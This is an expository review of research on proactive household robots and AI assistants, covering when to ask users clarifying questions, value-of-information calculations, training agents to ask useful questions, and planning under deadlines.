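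Adaptation matters more when a robot works in someone's home for weeks, because its actions change the daily routines it learns from. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studies household robots that move objects to where a person will need them, without being asked. Researchers have usually tested such robots offline, by comparing their predictions with a fixed record of what someone did alone. An offline test lowers a robot's score for putting a bowl in the wrong place, but it doesn't include a person who then has to look for the bowl.

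Patel and Chernova instead used a simulation in which the robot's actions affect what the user does next. It contains three households that follow realistic routines for several weeks. One simulated user is played by a language model. When the robot moves an object in a way that doesn't match the user's next planned use of it, the model decides whether to leave the object there, put it back, or take it to where the user will need it. A second, scripted user follows the original routine but skips any job the robot has already done and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them.

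Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, predict the person's next actions from past routines and carry them out. Their F1 scores were 0.63 and 0.68 offline, but fell to 0.22 and 0.002 with the adaptive user. The robots retrained every five days on records that included their own moves, so a mistake could change both the state of the house and what the robot learned next.

Patel and Chernova use a simple model to illustrate how errors build up when each mistake makes the next one more likely. Suppose a robot starts with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step, and every mistake adds one percentage point. After 90 mistakes, every action is wrong. Reaching that point takes about 235 steps on average, compared with 900 if the chance stayed at 10%. The model doesn't include recovery, so it describes a worst case.

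### GAP, a robot that learns which help people accept

Patel and Chernova's own method is called GAP, for grounding, anticipation and planning. In the grounding stage, a language model reads a record of each day's object movements and groups them into named goals, such as a cereal or oatmeal breakfast. It can create, rename or merge goals as it processes more days. For each goal, GAP then builds a graph that records the steps the person usually takes, how likely each step is to follow another, and when it tends to happen.

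GAP anticipates what the person needs by keeping 1,000 weighted guesses about what is going on, each with up to three unfinished goals. Each action the person takes may continue one of these goals, start another, or have no clear purpose. If the person undoes something the robot did, GAP lowers the weight of the guesses in which that step counted as done. A separate neural network predicts which goals the person will start next, and when.

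The planner considers any movement with a confidence above 0.1, so it doesn't wait until one goal is nearly certain. It then checks whether an earlier step has to come first, whether the time is right, and how often the person has accepted the same help before. After a rejection, it is less likely to repeat the action that day. Without these checks, the low threshold would let through a lot of unwanted help.

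The table gives the number of actions each method saved the person, minus those the person spent undoing the robot's work, as a percentage of what the person would have done alone. It also shows the share of the person's usual actions that changed because the robot had put an object in the wrong place:

| Method | Net actions saved: adaptive user | Scripted user | Actions disrupted: adaptive user | Scripted user |
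|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 20.3% | 10.6% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 19.5% | 62.1% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 30.8% | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| Known future | 44.4% | 51.3% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

With the adaptive user, STREAK added about 160 actions for every 100 the person would have taken without a robot, even though the researchers limited how much it could do at each step. GAP saved about 18 per 100. The last row shows a practical upper limit. Even a robot that knew the person's future moves could not save them all, because several often happen within the same time step.

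GAP mixes safer help with more speculative help. With the adaptive user, about a quarter of its actions prepared for goals the person had not started. Of these, 53% were correct, compared with 62% of its actions for goals already under way. If a correct move saves one action and a wrong one adds one, help is worthwhile only when more than half the moves are correct, so the early preparations were barely worth making by that measure. With the scripted user, 64% of the early preparations and 80% of the actions for goals under way were correct.

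GAP's own actions still affect how well it learns. With the scripted user, it saved 36.1% when it trained only on days when it had not acted, and 30.8% when its training included days when it had. When Patel and Chernova left rejected moves out of the training data, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points, probably because the data then looked even less like the house where the robot had to work.

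These results depend heavily on the simulated person. STREAK saved a fifth of the scripted user's actions but more than doubled the adaptive user's work, and without tests on real people, it is unclear which simulated user is more realistic. The adaptive user ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. GAP used the same model to name its goals, which could have favoured GAP, although the model did very badly when it controlled the robot alone. The evaluation also gives every action equal weight, and GAP evaluates each movement separately. Patel and Chernova list hedging under uncertainty among the abilities that household robots still need.

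The simulated person can start a planned job early but can't take up a new one. Patel and Chernova give the example of a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot trained on the old routine would keep preparing for scrambled eggs.

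## When should an assistant ask the user?

Hindsight optimization gives a robot no reason to ask the user a question. Whether a question is worth asking depends on its value of information, the expected improvement in the eventual action from one more piece of evidence:

value of a question = expected payoff of the best action after the answer − expected payoff of the best action now

The assistant should ask if the expected benefit of the user's answer exceeds the burden of the question. The value of computation is calculated in the same way, but here the user supplies the evidence and bears much of the burden.

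At a belief of 0.6 in tea, the kitchen robot's best action is to heat water for 3 points. If it asks "tea or coffee?" and the user always answers correctly, it earns 10, so the question is worth 7 points before its cost. But the robot could also find out by watching. Suppose it can watch for at most two signals, each right 80% of the time and each costing 1 point. It should fetch the tea things after a "tea" signal and watch once more after a "coffee" signal, which earns an average of

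0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × (6.36 − 1) − 1 = 5.36

Asking is therefore the best choice only if the penalty for asking is less than 10 − 5.36 = 4.64 points. With a penalty of 6, asking would still beat heating water at once, but watching would beat both. If the user's answers are right only 90% of the time, asking yields 8 points before the penalty, and the limit falls to 2.64.

Asking is also more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. At a belief of 0.857, a reliable answer adds 2.86 points if a wrong fetch loses 10 points, and 5.71 if it loses 30.

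### Letting a language model estimate the value

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model supply the numbers for this formula:

1. The model gives a probability to each possible goal.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each goal would reply, and re-estimates the probabilities as if each reply had arrived.
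4. The method works out the expected payoff of the best action after each reply, averages these, and subtracts the payoff of acting now and the cost of asking.
5. If the best question has a positive net value, the assistant asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

This was tested on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the model had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point. In a medical version, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to pick one of 15 diagnoses for 10 points. In the third task, it was given the flights a person had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to predict the next choice. The fourth was online shopping, with details such as size and colour removed from the request.

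Dong and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used the best results for the comparison.

Two games show how the stakes change the decision to ask. In the first, the model was 55% confident after eight questions that the animal was an alpaca. The value of another question did not exceed the penalty for asking it, so the method stopped there, with the right answer. Under a rule that required 90% confidence, the model asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. In the second game, a medical case, the model reached 90% confidence in irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and the threshold rule stopped there with the wrong diagnosis.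 With 10 points at stake, another question was still worth 0.70, against a penalty of 0.05. Under the method, the model asked four more questions, and the diagnosis changed to constipation.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The largest gain was 1.36 points, with the method scoring 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, played the animal and medical games and lost 0.05 points for each question it asked. The published accuracies imply that the score is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. Another table in the paper gives 4.05 and 3.79 for what appears to be the same setting, which would make the gain only 0.26.

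The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, while the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. Hay and colleagues proved that a one-step rule like this never asks too many questions if its probabilities are accurate, so the loss suggests that the model's estimates of how much the answers would help were too high.

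The method has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to assign a value to each outcome and to the user's effort. In these experiments the researchers chose both, and they counted every question as the same amount of effort, though a real user may find the tenth question more annoying than the first.

### Who loses when the assistant guesses

An assistant that maximises the average payoff will tend to guess what most people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study who bears the cost of that. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences about something the assistant is to make, such as a travel plan. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference departs from the group's taste with probability p. The assistant asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's payoff is

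n − k − B

so each question costs as much as one correct detail is worth.

Suppose there are ten preferences and the groups are equal in size. If the assistant asks no questions, it gets half the details right, for an average of 5. If it asks one, it can assume the other nine preferences match the answer. Any two of a user's preferences agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the average is 9 × (1 − 2p(1 − p)). That is 7.38 when p is 0.1 but 4.68 when p is 0.4. Asking one question is better than asking none only when p is below a third. When p is higher, the assistant learns too little from the answer about the other preferences.

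When one group of users is larger than the other, the average score can hide how badly the smaller group does. Suppose there are six preferences, nine users in ten belong to the larger group, and everyone shares their group's taste. If the assistant assumes the majority's taste without asking, the majority score 6 and the minority score 0, for an average of 5.4. Asking one question would identify the user's group with certainty and give everyone a score of 5. Because this lowers the average, an assistant that aims for the highest average shouldn't ask.

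Park and colleagues therefore also measure welfare in ways that give more weight to people who do badly. They tested this on the preferences of 5,000 people for ten kinds of sushi, subtracting the value of 0.3 of a correct detail from the payoff for each question. Four questions gave the highest average payoff. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine, and with a stronger one, to all ten. But more concern for fairness does not always mean more questions. In the theoretical model, where the deduction for each question is larger, the best number rises at first as the aversion grows, then eventually falls back to zero.

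A one-step rule could have failed on the sushi data, because asking one or two questions was no better than asking none, and the benefit appeared only with the third question.

### How soon the answer has to come

A question can lose its value while the assistant works, because the assistant may already have acted on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this in more than 6,000 runs of language-model agents on 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something important. The researchers sent the missing information as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed with complete instructions. The agents could not ask for it themselves.

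The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background context. The tasks came from three existing tests, which cover the use of software tools, office work in a simulated company, and repairs to real programs. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 on the tool tasks only. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

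| Tasks and missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tool use: input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Coding: goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding: input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
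| Coding: constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool tasks, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through the work raised the success rate by 38 percentage points. Supplying it at 50% raised the rate by 4 points, and at 70% it made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but without further instructions all the models produced JSON, a format for programs. A message at 10% asking for CSV, a plain table format, prevented the mistake. When the message came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

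Early on, asking about a missing input helped less than asking about the goal, but it kept helping until about halfway through the task. An agent can often find an input by itself. When a request mentioned "the customer database" without naming a table, agents looked through the tables until they found the right one. Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents check the goal within the first few actions and ask about inputs in the first half of the task.

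The abstract also says that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than none. The coding results contradict this. When a constraint was supplied 90% of the way through a task, the success rate was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it. Late goals and inputs helped too, presumably because an agent can still edit code it has already written. In the tool tasks, success was lower with a late input (0.25, compared with 0.33 without it), but the difference is about two of 28 cases. The samples are small throughout, which probably explains why some agents did better with late information than with complete instructions.

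In the office tasks, timing made little difference. Agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, and supplying a missing goal had no clear effect at any point. Asking the user is of little use when the agent would probably fail even with the answer.

### How often models ask, and when

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask a simulated user questions during the office tasks. Each model did 100 runs:

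| Model | Runs with a question | Average point of first question | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The models' instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Even so, the models typically asked their first question after the point at which learning a missing goal had lost most of its value in the tool tasks. However, they asked these questions during office tasks, not tool tasks, and an earlier answer about the goal might not have helped there either.

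GPT-5.2 asked questions more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded less often. It also asked more specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that asking less is better.

A slightly newer model also seldom asked. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long reports with citations. They altered detailed research questions by removing the scope, replacing technical terms with vague ones, or removing the user's stated preferences. They chose these changes after studying how three junior researchers reworded questions that the agent had not answered well. Nothing in the agents' instructions suggested that a question might be incomplete.

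GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6% to 18.1% of runs when all three kinds of detail were removed, depending on the set of questions. It asked in at most 9.5% when only one kind was removed. Two smaller agents trained for research asked in at most 4.4% of runs under any condition. Most of the time, the agents showed no sign of detecting that anything was missing.

On one set of questions, removing all the details cut GPT-5.4's score for covering what the user wanted to know from 0.61 to 0.22. The documents cited in its reports supported its claims about as well as before, so the user would get a well-sourced answer to a different question. One query was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, another agent wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs.

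### Training models to ask useful questions

Telling a model to ask when necessary doesn't reliably teach it when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a seven-billion-parameter model questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. When the prompt let it choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training on example conversations, it gave better answers but never asked for clarification.

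Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. The second depends on whether the question really was ambiguous:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model assigns ambiguity a probability of P, this second reward averages 0.6P − 0.3 for asking and −0.3P for not asking, so asking has the higher average reward when P is above one third. The designers have in effect set a threshold for asking, although a different balance of annoyance and error would require different numbers.

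After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.58 for the version that never asked. But only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. If the test has the same proportion, roughly 60% of the model's requests for clarification were unnecessary, because clear questions were much more common.

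Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model to ask questions on behalf of an agent in simulated customer service. Its reward is

log P(true goal | after the answer) − log P(true goal | before the question)

averaged over the words that describe the goal. A reliable "tea" would earn the kitchen robot 0.51 at a belief of 0.6, but only 0.04 at 0.96. Staying silent earns zero, and a confusing exchange can earn less than that. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that the model could not succeed with vague ones.

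The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The trained model asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps to the total. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions and lowered success to 23.0%. Forcing the trained model to ask more questions raised success at first, but success then levelled off or fell.

Most of the improvement came from 50 airline tasks, so the average is uncertain. The reward also doesn't account for how the information will be used, so in the kitchen it would favour asking about the mug over asking about the milk, which matters more.

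### Questions that users cannot answer

Some relevant questions are useless because the user doesn't know the answer. Suppose the kitchen user has only an even chance of knowing which drink they want well enough to say, and the robot goes back to watching if they can't. Asking is then worthwhile only if the penalty for the question is less than 2.32 points, half of 4.64.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports and had models ask about it before a coding agent began work. A question counted as answerable if the answer appeared in the original report. Users can usually share an error message or say which version they have installed, but they usually can't say in what order a program runs its internal components.

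The researchers also estimated which missing details best predicted whether the agent would fix the fault. Error messages came first, although the ranking was uncertain. They then trained a model called CLARITI, with eight billion parameters, to ask questions that were relevant, answerable, specific to the fault and not already answered in the report. On 250 incomplete reports, the results were:

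| Source of the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Original report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three reports, so its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. About a quarter of CLARITI's questions were about the error itself, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none.

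Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent did only slightly better by asking than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text, but this result doesn't show that they do. The share of answerable questions also fell only from 37% to 34%, so something else about the questions probably changed too.

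As in the other two training studies, a language model played the user. In this study, the model could look up the missing information. Real users may misremember or misunderstand, or they may not have decided what they want, like the user who wanted a poem about an animal.

### What a question costs the user

None of these experiments measured how much of a burden answering is for a person. Gulati and colleagues cite older research which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that recovering from a badly timed one takes effort. The kitchen robot might reasonably ask a user who is standing at the counter but watch one who is on the phone, even if its belief about the drink is the same.

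The number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on the user. One of GPT-5 Nano's questions asked for the whole process of building a document, including the commands, the configuration and any custom scripts. CLARITI asked the same user for a screenshot. GPT-5 Nano's request counts as one question but could take much longer to answer than CLARITI's.

An assistant can reduce the delay by working while it waits for an answer. If the robot can talk and heat water at the same time, asking takes some effort from the user but no extra time. Likewise, an agent writing a report could ask about the format and start reading the sources before the user replies. This works only if part of the task doesn't depend on the answer.

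### Stating an assumption and carrying on

The robot can also say "I'll get the tea things" and set off. A user who wants tea doesn't have to reply. Suppose a user who wants coffee objects in time with probability r, and the robot can then switch at no loss. At a belief of 0.6, the average payoff is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10r − 10(1 − r)) = 2 + 8r

Stating the assumption beats heating water if r, the share of coffee drinkers who object in time, is above 0.125, and beats watching for two signals if r is above 0.42. If r is 0.9, the robot earns 9.2, so stating the assumption is better than asking any question that reduces its earnings by more than 0.8. Only users for whom the guess was wrong have to reply, though everyone has to listen.

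Stating an assumption helps only if the user notices it before the work is done. An assumption stated in the middle of a long report comes too late, because the agent has already done the research. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents that recognised a gap usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, their reports lost more quality than those of agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap.

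This doesn't show that stating the assumption made the reports worse. Agents probably notice serious gaps more easily, and those gaps do more damage whatever the agent does. The researchers give a similar explanation. To find out whether stating assumptions helps, someone would have to compare reports for the same requests with and without stated assumptions, and let users respond.

### What developers advise and what agents do

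Developers' published rules favour asking selectively. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told assistants to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example of a misunderstanding is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. An earlier edition included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which Zvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI reorganised the document around broader values in October 2026 and left more to the model's judgment.

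Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can take a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working. The constitution advises particular caution just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. This advice is close to what one would conclude from weighing the value of a question, but neither company gives a formula or says how much weight an interruption should get.

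Anthropic has also measured how often Claude Code, its programming agent, stops to ask. The data cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. These rates are per turn, so they can't be compared directly with the share of whole runs in Gulati and colleagues' test.

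Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer users a choice between approaches, 21% were to seek diagnostic information and 13% were to clarify a vague request. When people interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context. Perhaps Claude Code should have asked for some of that context.

Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. The share of sessions in which it can act without approval for each step rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% with experience, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. Because experienced users are used to letting the agent run and correcting it, the agent may only need to state its assumption clearly instead of asking them a question. The figures don't show how many of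 Claude Code's questions led to a better result.

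## What changes when the world does not wait and actions cannot be undone?

An assistant that keeps thinking can miss its chance to help, but if it acts early it may do something it can't undo. Suppose the kitchen robot now has to open the last sealed packet to fetch something, so a wrong fetch loses 40 points instead of 10. The threshold for fetching instead of heating water rises from 0.65 to 43 ÷ 50 = 0.86. One "tea" signal was enough to produce a belief of 0.857 in tea, which no longer justifies fetching the tea things. Fetching them is now worth 2.86 points on average, compared with 3 for heating water.

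A larger loss also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose someone else is using the kettle, so the robot can only fetch or do nothing. If it is 0.857 confident that the user wants tea, fetching the tea things immediately is worth 2.86 points. It could instead wait for another signal that is right 80% of the time, then fetch them if the signal is "tea" and do nothing if it is "coffee". The signal will be "tea" 71% of the time, and fetching is then worth 8 points, so waiting is worth 5.71 points before any penalty for the delay. The difference of 2.86 points is the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives. When a wrong fetch loses only 10 points, the same signal is worth nothing on its own.

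Waiting has this value only because the robot can't reseal the packet. If it could undo a wrong fetch at no loss, it could fetch the tea things now and still respond to the signal. The user also has to be there when the robot acts. If the user might leave before then, waiting beats fetching immediately only when the chance of their leaving is below one half.

### Dividing planning time among options that expire

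An assistant can also run out of time while it works out how to do something. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that has several unfinished plans and one processor. For example, it may have one plan for reaching the airport by bus and another by taxi. If each plan needs five more minutes of computing and both expire in six, an agent that divides its time equally finishes neither.

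The agent chooses which plan gets the next unit of computing time. For each plan, it has one probability distribution for the computing time still needed and another for the deadline. It tries to maximise the probability that at least one plan is ready in time. If the plans' chances are independent and plan i is ready in time with probability sᵢ, that probability is

1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

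Shperberg and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even when the agent knows every deadline, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, where the task is to pick the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item becomes a plan, its weight becomes computing time, its value becomes a small chance of success, and the weight limit becomes a shared deadline.

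A fast method exists if the agent knows the deadlines and each further unit of computing on a plan lowers the logarithm of the plan's failure probability by less than the unit before. Real planning rarely meets the second condition, because the first few units usually have almost no chance of completing a plan.

For the general case, the researchers suggest a greedy rule, which picks whatever looks best now without scheduling the rest. It gives the next unit of time to the plan with the highest value of

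−ln(1 − f) ÷ e

where f is the probability that the plan will be ready in time if it gets e units of computing, and e is whatever amount makes the ratio largest. A plan with a 50% chance after 5 seconds scores 0.139, and a plan with an 80% chance after 20 seconds scores 0.080, so the agent works on the first. The original rule also had a bonus for early deadlines, but it worked best in the tests with the bonus set to zero.

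The greedy rule succeeded in 77% of simulated runs on average, compared with 60% for the method designed for diminishing returns, 52% for always working on the most promising plan, and 36% for equal shares. In the six settings small enough to compute the best possible policy, the greedy rule's success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points below that policy's. In one of them, finding the best policy took 147 seconds, while the greedy rule took 0.07 seconds.

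### Starting before the plan is finished

*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent act while it is still planning. At each moment, the agent chooses which of several plans to work on and whether to carry out the next step of one of them. Taking a step rules out every plan that doesn't have that step at that point.

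In their example, the agent has 30 minutes to reach an airport terminal:

- **Train:** It leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. There is a 20% chance that the agent then needs a 10-minute bus ride. Completing this plan takes 8 minutes of computing.
- **Taxi:** The call and the ride take 22 minutes. Paying takes 1 minute or 10, with equal chances. Completing this plan takes 4 minutes of computing or 8, with equal chances.

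If the agent has to finish planning before it moves, it misses the train. The taxi works only if both the computing and the payment are quick, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent that can move before it finishes planning works on the taxi plan for 4 minutes and calls a taxi if the result is good. Otherwise, it boards the train and plans the rest on the way. Its chance of arriving on time is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, even though boarding the train rules out the taxi for good.

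This problem is also NP-hard, because it includes the earlier one as a special case. It becomes manageable if the agent knows the latest time the rest of each plan could start, and either each plan has only a few steps settled so far or all the plans can tolerate the same delay. Elboher and colleagues prove that when the agent knows those times, at least one best policy is "lazy", meaning that it takes each step as late as it can without making the plan fail. In this model, waiting keeps other plans available, and finishing early brings no benefit. An assistant should not wait this long if its user loses something with every minute of delay.

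Computing the best policy was impractical with more than two plans. In tests of faster methods on sliding-tile puzzles with a deadline, those that finished planning before moving did worse as each move took longer. One alternative divides its computing time as if it will never move early, and makes a move only when the plan it is working on would otherwise fail. Another works out the latest possible time for each move and fits the computing around those times. The second alternative succeeded somewhat more often, but the first was orders of magnitude faster.

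A planner in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) used this idea, and when time was tight it did better than finishing the plan before acting. But it rated plans too low, because it still rated them as if the agent had to finish planning before taking the first step. If a train leaves in 6 minutes and the plan needs 10 more minutes of computing, the plan is rated zero, even though the agent could finish planning on board.

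Coles, Karpas and colleagues correct this with a second rating in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values* (2025). This rating is the probability of completing the plan in time if the agent has already taken all the steps worked out so far. Once the agent is on the train, the 6-minute deadline no longer applies, and only later ones matter. The planner alternates between the plan with the best second rating and the plan that looks closest to completion. This also helps it examine "poisoned chalices", first steps that look attractive only because the planner has barely explored what follows. Taking one can make the goal unreachable.

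They tested the planner on 100 simulated factory problems, each with one, two or three robots and at eight processor speeds. The table shows how many of the 800 runs each planner solved:

| Robots | Planning first | 2024 planner | 2025 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 588 | 593 |
| 2 | 108 | 259 | 267 |
| 3 | 25 | 99 | 112 |

The researchers picked the older planners' best settings in hindsight for each processor speed, while the 2025 planner used the same setting throughout. Planning was harder with two or three robots, and in those problems acting before the plan was complete made a large difference. The new rating helped much less, and at the slowest speed the 2024 planner solved more problems than the 2025 one.

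### When to pause and how far to commit

A robot that can move while it plans must also decide when to stand still while it plans, and how many steps of an unfinished plan to commit to when it moves. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* (O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, 2015) examines both decisions.

The pause rule compares the length of a pause with the travel time that more searching is likely to save. If a one-second pause has a 30% chance of revealing a route that is four seconds shorter, it saves 1.2 seconds of travel on average, so it is worth taking. Under the commitment rule, the agent follows the planned path to the first real choice of route where more searching would save more time than redoing the search from there would take.

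They measured the total time from receiving a goal to reaching it on four small maps:

| Map | Plan the whole route first | Commit to every planned step | Pause rule | Commitment rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 5,322 | 970 | 4,238 | 241 |
| One long wall | 102 | 717 | 101 | 441 | 140 |
| Many small obstacles | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| Winding corridor with a way round | 177 | 638 | 161 | 4,794 | 161 |

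No fixed strategy works everywhere. Planning the whole route first worked very well on maps with dead ends, but among small obstacles it was about ten times slower than moving immediately. The combined rules came close to the better choice on every map. They also matched or beat the earlier real-time methods on larger tests, including a sliding puzzle and video games.

The rules worked better than you would expect from their assumptions. To estimate the benefit of a pause, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml assume that the further the robot searches, the less likely a route's estimated length is to change. More searching should make a change more likely, because the estimate can't change without any searching. They acknowledge that their probability model fits the data poorly and that its success is surprising.

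### When the goal is unknown as well

All these agents know their goal and lack only a complete plan, which they can eventually find with more computation. The kitchen robot may have complete plans for both drinks and still not know which one to make.

The robot can still start with a step that both plans share, such as heating water, which rules out neither drink. It can also use quiet moments to finish both plans, as long as it delays any step that would rule one out.

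Expiry applies here too, and different goals can expire at different times. Suppose the user leaves after five slots, and coffee takes four slots to make while tea takes two. The robot can wait until the end of the third slot to start the tea, but it must start the coffee by the end of the first. If it is still watching after that, it has in effect decided against coffee. A robot that considers only its belief about what the user wants could overlook this.

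The formula for the chance of success doesn't apply here, because it treats the plans as independent and the user wants exactly one drink. Suppose the robot has finished both plans and assigns a probability of 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to coffee. The formula gives a 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76 chance that one of the plans is right, but the true chance is 1 if the user does want one of the two. The robot still has to pick one, and it loses points if it picks wrong, whereas in the planning models any plan completed in time counts as a success.

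### Language models in a world that keeps moving

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* tests models on three games that keep running while the model produces tokens. In Freeway the player crosses a road, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it cooks with a partner who acts independently. The game advances one step each time the model produces a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked.

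The researchers compared three designs built on DeepSeek models that newer ones have since overtaken. A reactive agent answers within each step, with little reasoning. A planning agent reasons for as long as it needs and then carries out a series of moves. AgileThinker runs both at once, and its fast model can read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. Averaged over the three games at medium difficulty, the scores out of 1 were:

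| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent often reasoned well, but about a situation that no longer existed. In one game of Snake, it steered into a wall because the snake had moved while it was thinking. AgileThinker's fast model could correct for such changes while still using the slow model's longer-term ideas. On easy versions of the games, the reactive agent scored 0.89 and AgileThinker 0.88, so adding the slow model didn't help there.

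These games ran slowly in real time. Generating 8,000 tokens took about six minutes at the measured speed, and AgileThinker kept its lead when the games ran by the clock at that pace. Faster models would shorten the delay, but a household robot has only seconds to respond. Only Overcooked has a partner whose intentions matter, and that partner is a script that picks its next job at random.

An assistant's default action while it decides also matters. A kitchen robot stands still while it thinks, which is usually safe. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) describes games in which the last command stays active, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. Similarly, an assistant that is steering or pouring may keep doing so while it decides what to do next.

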